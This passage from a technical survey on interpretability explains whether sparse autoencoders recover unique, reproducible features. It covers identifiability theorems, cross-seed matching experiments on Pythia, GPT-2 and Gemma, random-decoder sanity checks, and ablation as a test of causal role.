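Let each activation vector be a mixture of two sources,

$$h = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2, \qquad v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1),$$

and suppose we can observe only $h$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density of $h$ is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$. This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Define

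$$t_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variables $t_1$ and $t_2$ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the same $h$ equals $t_1 u_1 + t_2 u_2$, with $u_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The new directions fit the data exactly as well as the old ones and satisfy the same assumptions. More data would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both give the same distribution.

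Suppose instead that each source is zero 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and Gaussian otherwise. About 81 per cent of the vectors are then zero. Another 18 per cent have exactly one active source, so they lie on the line through the origin along $v_1$ or $v_2$. Only 1 per cent lie elsewhere. A plot of the data would show both lines, and the directions could be read from it. The rotated description is now clearly worse. Both $t_1$ and $t_2$ are active on nearly every non-zero vector, so it uses an average of 0.38 active sources per vector, while the original uses 0.2. Its sources are also not independent, since $t_1$ and $t_2$ always have the same absolute value on the lines.

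We can still call either line the first, replace $v_1$ with $-v_1$ and $s_1$ with $-s_1$, or double $v_1$ and halve $s_1$. The lines therefore determine the directions up to order, sign and scale, and we don't need to know what either source is about.

Independence, like sparsity, can remove the ambiguity. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the components independent, and it can succeed if the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, apply it to whole networks. They build on an earlier result that, with perfect training on infinite data, a given type of language model always learns the same final representation up to an invertible linear map, which need not preserve cosines. Whitening, which rescales the data to form a round cloud, reduces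 the ambiguity to a rotation, and ICA then reduces it to reordering and changes of sign. In their experiments on pairs of separately trained models, ICA removed only part of the ambiguity. It achieved 25 per cent of the improvement that the best rotation gave over the best reordering for two small language models, and 40 per cent for two image classifiers.

The argument from lines also works when there are more features than dimensions, since more than two lines can be visible in a plane. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the true features, up to reordering, when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives an identifiability theorem that covers superposition and does not require knowing the number of features. But the theorem limits how many features each data point can contain, and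 recovering individual features can become impossible if its conditions fail.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability for SAEs by comparing training runs. Let $D$ be the dictionary of one SAE, with one direction per column, and let $z(h)$ be its *code* for an activation vector, which is the list of its latents' activations. Let $D'$ and $z'(h)$ belong to a second SAE, trained independently on the same distribution. In the limit of infinite data, the model is nearly identifiable if there is a signed permutation matrix $\Pi$ such that

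$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^\top \rVert \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert z(h) - \Pi z'(h) \rVert \le \epsilon_z$$

for almost every $h$, with small values of $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_z$. A signed permutation matrix has one entry of $1$ or $-1$ in each row and column and zeros everywhere else, so it can reorder latents and reverse their signs. The same matching has to work for the dictionary and for the codes of nearly all inputs.

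The definition mentions codes separately because two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still use different latents. Take four directions of length one in a plane:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad v_3 \approx (0.89, 0.45), \quad v_4 \approx (0.45, 0.89).$$

The vector $(1, 1)$ equals $v_1 + v_2$, but it also equals about $0.75\,v_3 + 0.75\,v_4$. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ does not favour either. A penalty on the sum of the activations would favour the code with $v_3$ and $v_4$, because its sum is about 1.5 instead of 2, but this does not show that those are the features the network uses.

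Nelson and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. For any $k$ from 2 up to the number of dimensions, there is a dictionary for which the choice of latents can be ambiguous. If a continuous encoder for this dictionary uses at most $k$ latents per input and the ambiguous plane is in use, another encoder reconstructs every input equally well but uses different latents on some of them. Comparing dictionaries is therefore not enough to establish that two SAEs identify the same features in a given text. The theorem does not show that every dictionary has this problem, because the proof uses an extreme dictionary whose directions all lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace.

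### Restricted isometry

The ambiguity arises because some combination of directions cancels out. In the example, $v_1 + v_2 - 0.75\,v_3 - 0.75\,v_4$ is approximately zero. The restricted isometry property excludes such cancellations among small sets of latents. It requires that

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ with few non-zero entries, where $\delta$ is a constant below 1. In other words, the reconstruction must have roughly the same length as the code.

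Suppose that two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active latents, reconstruct the same vector exactly. Then $D(z - z') = 0$. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so if the property holds for codes of that size,

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 \le 0,$$

and therefore $z = z'$. If each reconstruction has an error of at most $\epsilon$, the same argument shows that the codes differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1 - \delta}$.

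For two directions with cosine $c$, the smallest possible $\delta$ is $|c|$. Features C and D from the previous section have a cosine of $-0.4$, so their smallest $\delta$ is $0.4$. Two opposite directions have $\delta = 1$. The property therefore fails if a dictionary contains an opposed pair, such as those Sun and Stolfo found, and allows both latents to be active at once.

Checking the property for a whole dictionary is impractical because there are too many sets of $2k$ latents. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets that occur in practice. They take the latents active on one input, add those active on another, and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only latents from this combined set. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. To measure it on a set $S$, they calculate the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of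 the table of cosines. Because the directions have length one, this equals

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} \cos^2(v_i, v_j),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of latents in the set. It uses only cosines and information about which latents fire, which rotation preserves, and involves no labels.

However, this average is easier to keep low than $\delta$. In a set of 80 latents, a combination that cancels exactly contributes an eigenvalue of zero, which adds only $1/80$, or 0.0125, to the average. A low average is therefore good evidence that the latents are mostly distinct, but it doesn't show that the property holds.

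### Latents that always occur together

Low reconstruction error and restricted isometry make the codes nearly unique if we already know the dictionary. To show that two runs must also learn the same dictionary, Nelson and colleagues need assumptions about the data. The most important is *sufficient richness*, which requires that, for every latent, two independently chosen inputs have some chance of both activating it and sharing no other active latent.

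The proof uses the subspace of activation space spanned by the latents active on each input. If two SAEs reconstruct accurately, each such subspace of one must lie close to a subspace of the other. Two subspaces that share only latent A meet in a line along A's direction. The corresponding subspaces in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, so that SAE must have a latent with nearly the same direction, up to sign. Repeating this argument for every latent pairs the latents of the two SAEs.

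If latents A and B always occur together, every patch that contains A also contains B. The patches can then isolate the plane spanned by A and B, but not their individual directions within it. This is the same problem as with the Gaussian sources. More inputs on which A and B occur together will not solve it, but an input on which A fires alone might.

The assumption also excludes less extreme cases. Suppose a latent G fires only on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a latent H fires on text about bridges in general, including whenever G fires. H can fire without G, so they don't always occur together. But any two inputs that activate G also both activate H, so G fails the condition. An SAE that allows negative activations could replace G's direction with a mixture of G and H and adjust H's activation to compensate, using the same number of latents. Many ordinary categories are nested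 like this, so sufficient richness may often fail for real features.

The theorem also needs *sufficient diversity*, meaning that the strengths of the latents active together must vary in enough independent ways. Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this assumption was too weak when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from an AI model. They replaced it with a stronger one and repaired the proof. They also found that a second part of the richness assumption, about pairs of latents, was unnecessary. Their argument that the stronger assumption supplies the varied sets of codes used in the Lean proof has not yet been checked in Lean.

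Under these assumptions, the differences between the dictionaries and between the codes shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. But the theorem applies only when the error is very small. With $k = 40$, the stated bound allows an error of at most about 0.7 per cent of an activation vector's length, even in the best case of $\delta = 0$. The most accurate SAE that the researchers trained on a real language model had a mean squared error of 0.148 on vectors of length one, or an error of about 38 per cent of the length. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which SAEs would agree, but it doesn't explain how much current SAEs agree.

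### How much the changes helped

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a standard TopK SAE. They let activations be negative and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value, so one latent could represent both directions along a line. They added a penalty based on the average described above. They also replaced the simple encoder with one that revises its code over five steps.

They trained several SAEs of each kind from different random seeds and matched the latents of each pair of dictionaries by cosine similarity. The table gives the average absolute cosine between matched directions, followed by the overlap between codes, which is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and DINOv2 is an image model.

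| SAE (each row adds a change) | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| Penalty added | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes raised the SAEs' agreement from poor to almost perfect. Part of this gain comes from how the researchers made the data. The true features could be positive or negative, so a standard SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent 4,096 of them but had only 4,096.

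The second row shows that dictionaries can agree well while their codes agree poorly. The cause here was the simple encoder, which failed to find codes that the dictionary largely determined. When the researchers computed codes from the same dictionaries with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

The results on real activations are less encouraging. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap on Pythia-160M from 0.398 to 0.631, but adding the penalty lowered it again. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models, but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect training fails to find the best solution, but they also say the SAEs may be too small. Low reconstruction error therefore does not reliably indicate that another run would find the same latents.

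### Agreement and truth

Even if every run gave the same dictionary, the dictionary could be wrong. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call agreement between runs *statistical identifiability* and the stronger property, recovery of the underlying sources, *structural identifiability*.

Suppose a network has two features that always occur together with equal strength on the training data, but later layers use them separately. Every activation vector produced by this pair lies on a single line between their directions. Every SAE could learn that line as one latent, so the runs would match perfectly and still have the wrong number of features. An SAE's design can also cause the same error in every run, such as splitting one feature into an opposed pair.

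Structural identifiability requires assumptions about how the data was generated. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove it for networks that reconstruct their inputs perfectly, if the data came from independent, non-Gaussian sources through a smooth process that roughly preserves distances. Researchers can check the result on artificial images, whose sources they know, but not on a language model. Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that their SAEs recover the true features.

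If SAEs from two runs produce incompatible results about which features a network uses, they can't both be right, but both could be useful if the network has several good decompositions, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

### Natural latents

The results so far compare runs of one method on one kind of data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask more generally when two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables must have one agent's variable be a function of the other's. They call these variables latents in the usual statistical sense, not in the sense of SAE units.

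Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they agree on the probability of every combination of values. Alice's model contains a latent variable $\Lambda_A$, and Bob's contains $\Lambda_B$. Each latent variable satisfies *mediation*, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know its value. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two batches of rolls of the same die, they are related only through the die's unknown bias. Someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one batch from the other.

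Alice wants a guarantee that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, whatever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when $\Lambda_A$ also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that its value can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

To see that redundancy is enough, write $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda_B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so knowing $\Lambda_B$ fixes $\Lambda_A$. To see that redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because $X_1$ is constant once we know it, and so independent of $X_2$. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so $\Lambda_A$ must be a function of $X_1$.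 By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$.

Exact natural latents are rare. Two correlated Gaussian variables have none, because no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other, and a constant can't explain the correlation. The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures in bits how much uncertainty about one variable remains when we know another. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits.

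Two natural latents for the same observables must determine each other, so two agents who each use one have the same information, possibly in different forms. The latents can differ by much more than the signed permutations allowed in the SAE results. For example, the temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two distant parts of it, and so is the cube of the temperature. The theorem does not determine a direction, a scale or a way to divide the information among several variables.

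The conditions are also hard to apply to neural networks. Two language models rarely make identical predictions, and we have to decide how to divide their data into $X_1$ and $X_2$. A network need not contain a variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, but they do not prove it. Even when Alice has her guarantee, Bob may have no separate component for her variable. He could track every molecule in the gas, which is enough information to calculate the temperature, without representing temperature as a feature.

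## Whether repeated training finds the same features

The uniqueness theorems require far more accurate reconstruction than current SAEs achieve, so we need experiments to measure how much real SAEs agree. The usual experiment is to train several SAEs on the same activation vectors from different random starting weights and look for latents that occur in more than one run.

### Matching latents

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two SAEs first have to pair the latents of one with those of the other. They usually measure the cosine similarity between decoder columns, and some also compare encoder rows.

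Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other, even if several latents end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose one SAE has latents P and Q, and the other has R and S. P has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with R and 0.1 with S, while Q has 0.8 with R and 0.2 with S. Many-to-one matching pairs both P and Q with R. One-to-one matching pairs P with R and Q with S, for a total of 1.1 rather than 0.9, even though Q and S are barely similar.

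Both methods give every latent a partner, however poor, so researchers add a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. This is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, even the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which leaves room for real differences between matched latents. One latent can match two others that don't match each other, so a match doesn't establish that two latents are the same feature.

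### Agreement between two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by their encoders and once by their decoders. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

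The cosine similarities fell into two groups, latents that closely matched their partners and latents that hardly resembled them, which partly justifies the threshold. Replacing one-to-one matching with many-to-one barely changed the share.

Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested this share would level off above zero. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in a second SAE fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE could have missed the citation latent.

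More training data also increases agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million vectors reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Under the strict rule, however, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2 per cent of its latents with the reference when trained on 5 million vectors, and 29 per cent when trained on 50 million.

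At 5 million, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder columns was 0.45. Such pairs can fire on very different text. In another SAE, a latent that fired on medical words had a partner that fired on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same latent number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights, so agreement between independent seeds may well be lower.

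### Splitting and merging

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which latents an SAE learns. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

If larger SAEs only split the latents of smaller ones, they would describe the same features in more detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually reduced the smaller SAE's error if the latent's cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding a more similar latent usually increased the error because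 the SAE then represented the same information twice, so the researchers had to remove the latents it overlapped with. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

Larger SAEs can also merge latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by adding "blue" and "square". If these directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the activations sum to 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for every combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square" and needs an activation of only about 1.41. Both a limit on active latents and a penalty on the sum of activations therefore favour the combined latent, even if colour and shape are independent.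 The combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it would barely count as a match for either. Latents from SAEs of different sizes can therefore match even when one of them combines two features that the other SAE represents separately.

The researchers looked for mergers in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first, treating each column as an activation vector. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each column. It split a latent that fired on Albert Einstein into parts that the researchers described as science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

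This is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder columns, so the parts left out much of a typical latent's direction. We also can't tell from this result whether the network itself represents Einstein as one feature or several.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the problem of SAE size in terms of an ideal number of concepts for a layer. An SAE with too few latents must omit or combine some concepts, and one with too many must duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. But the ideal number depends on how finely we divide the concepts, so we can't use it to determine how many features there are until we have made that choice.

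### Ninety-six runs

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per input. The data and their order were the same in every run, so only the starting weights differed. For a latent in one run with decoder direction $v_i$, they calculated

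$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(v_i, v_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $v_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$. The term for run $k$ is 1 if that run has at least one latent close enough to $v_i$, and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the other runs in which the latent reappears.

The average was about 0.75, which is also the average share of one run's latents that have a match in another run. This seems much better than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Their many-to-one matching probably matters less, since one-to-one matching selected nearly the same latents.

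About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and the researchers call these stable. Another 10 per cent, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More than a third of latents fall between the two cut-offs and belong to neither group.

More training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The share varied between settings, from 0.5 per cent in one layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47 per cent for a large dictionary on Pythia-160M.

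In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable latents, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stability of latents in the trained model therefore depends on what the network has learned, not just on the SAE method or the text.

### How much the unstable latents matter

Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero, and separately those of $4N$ unstable ones. They measured how much this reduced explained variance, the share of the variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its next-token predictions became.

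Removing unstable latents had little effect on either measure, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. The test adjusts for how often latents fire, so we can't attribute the difference to unstable latents firing less often. But the result is an average over ordinary text, and an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on particular inputs.

Unstable and stable latents also tended to fire on different kinds of text. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, 39 per cent of the unstable ones had descriptions containing the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 per cent. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "wr", while a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar constructions.

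### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent might be an accident of one run, or it might be one of many equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. For example, the activation vectors might be spread evenly over a disc in a plane. If an SAE has three latents whose directions point from the disc's centre to 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, every point on the disc lies along one of these directions or between two neighbouring ones, so the SAE can reconstruct any point with at most two latents.

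The arrows would reconstruct the disc just as well if they were turned to 2, 6 and 10, because the disc looks the same from every angle, like the cloud of Gaussian data in the previous section. Each new arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest old ones, a cosine of 0.5. The two sets span the same plane but have no latents in common.

In a plane, arrows from different runs can easily match by chance. If every run turned the arrows by a random amount, a given arrow would still have a match in about three runs out of four. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, however, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a latent might never have a match.

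Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions of a group of latents spread. For unstable latents, it was 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked almost as well on a new run as on the original.

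Unstable latents occupy a region that recurs, even though none of them recurs reliably by itself. But the region has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, which is most of the space. It includes latents for many unrelated word fragments, so we can't treat it as one large feature.

The same researchers used synthetic data to test whether a shared subspace could cause instability. They generated the data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces learned for these 20 were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

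Rotation within the plane probably can't explain a rate this low. If several latents were spread around a plane, most would have a match by chance, so many of the latents learned for these features must point partly out of the plane or be missing. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace makes them hard to recover individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

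### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts are hard to represent with a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined a Llama model's activation vectors for days of the week, colours, temperatures and ages. The vectors lay along curves and surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. Days of the week formed a loop, with neighbouring days close together. Moving an activation vector from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

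An SAE can *capture* such a loop with a small group of latents that fire together and span the loop's plane. It can also *tile* the loop with latents that each fire on one stretch, such as the days around the weekend. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often mixed these strategies and used many overlapping latents, a pattern they call dilution.

All of these solutions can give accurate reconstructions, so SAEs with different starting weights may learn different ones. One run might have a latent for Saturday and Sunday while another has one for Friday and Saturday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the differences between runs. This is plausible for concepts like days of the week, but it fits the unstable latents in GPT-2 less well, because a latent for words beginning with "wr", for example, is not obviously part of a continuous range of values.

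### Known features and random directions

SAEs can agree and still be wrong, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each vector. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

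In an easy version where every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Three other designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of these, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity with the feature was above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained.

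In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. They recovered mainly the most common features. Different runs of such an SAE could agree well simply because they found the same common features and missed the same rare ones.

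For real networks, researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. In one, the decoder directions were fixed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well the single most informative latent predicts a concept such as sentiment (chance is 0.5). The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

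| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder was kept near its random start scored almost as well as the fully trained one on most measures, and its automatic descriptions were nearly as accurate (0.88 compared with 0.90). Yet its directions are very unlikely to be those of the network's features, because with this many dimensions, the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is practically zero.

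Across several layers and models, fully trained SAEs still had significantly higher explained variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, higher probing scores in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. Training therefore made a difference, but a high score remains weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

Repeating the training with different seeds would immediately reveal a fixed random decoder, because the resulting decoders would have almost no directions in common. Recurrence is therefore better than the standard scores at detecting such decoders.

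### Making SAEs more stable

Some SAE designs are much more reproducible than others. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer of GPT-2. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold for firing.

| SAE | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
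| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed less accurately for the number of latents they used. JumpReLU is a better compromise, with the same explained variance as the last TopK SAE and about a third as many unstable latents, though slightly more active latents. In the artificial tests, however, the less stable TopK design recovered far more known features than JumpReLU, although Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that this advantage carried over to real activations.

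Another remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of working latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of latents stopped working because their weights shrank to zero, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less, from under about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

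Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But during that training, some latents changed into ones that reappeared less often, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

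Pooling is the most convincing of these remedies because it reduces accuracy only slightly, but it requires training many SAEs. The pooled SAE is more reproducible partly because the researchers chose latents that the runs agree on, so its reproducibility doesn't show that the latents they left out correspond to nothing in the network.

### Directions or subspaces

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, not just individual directions, as its basic units. This seems right for the days of the week. If one run tiles the loop with seven latents and another captures it with three, the latent counts differ, but both runs find the same plane and the same loop.

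But recurring subspaces are too easy to find, because the whole activation space recurs in every run, and so does the span of any collection of stable latents. To count features as subspaces, we need a rule for which latents belong together. One natural rule is to look for the smallest subspaces that recur. A latent that recurs by itself then gives a one-dimensional subspace, so about half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment could still count as single directions. We would use a plane only where no direction within it recurred.

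Bhalla and colleagues find candidate groups of latents without labels. They fit a statistical model to which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to, then group those with strong connections of either kind. The negative connections matter because latents that tile a loop may rarely fire on the same input. In artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. Similarity between directions is less reliable because latents on opposite sides of a loop can point in opposite directions.

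Even with a good grouping, a subspace leaves out information. Days of the week and months of the year could each form a loop in a plane, but we couldn't work out from the planes alone how many values each loop has or which values are neighbours. If the activation vectors fill a plane evenly, we also can't determine by repeated training whether the plane holds one feature with two dimensions or two features with one dimension each.

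## Distinguishing features by their causal role

So far we have compared features by when they fire and which direction they point in. We can also change a feature and see what happens to the network's output. We could then count two features as different if changing them has different effects on later layers and the final prediction.

Interventions can reveal differences between features that observation misses. If two features always occur together, an SAE may learn them as one latent. But if later layers use them separately, changing one alone will have a different effect from changing the other alone.

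Interventions could also separate features that would get the same label. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector $t_i$ a transformed copy of the previous token's, giving $t_i + At_{i-1}$. If $v$ is a direction for toxic text, the layer's output has a second such direction, $Av$, which indicates that the previous token was toxic. The two could affect the next word differently, so removing only $Av$ might achieve little. They present this as a plausible result of how transformers work but don't show that it happens.

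As with firing patterns, one difference in effects is enough to show that there are two features, but there could still be two even if no difference has been found so far.

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove part of a network's activations and measure how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average, and resampling replaces them with their values on another input.

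Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs can give different results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to pick the right capital city from two options, and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by about 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model needed this nearly constant signal to answer well, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

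Two features can match under one kind of ablation and differ under another. Whether they have the same causal role therefore depends on which interventions we allow, just as discernibility depends on the vocabulary.

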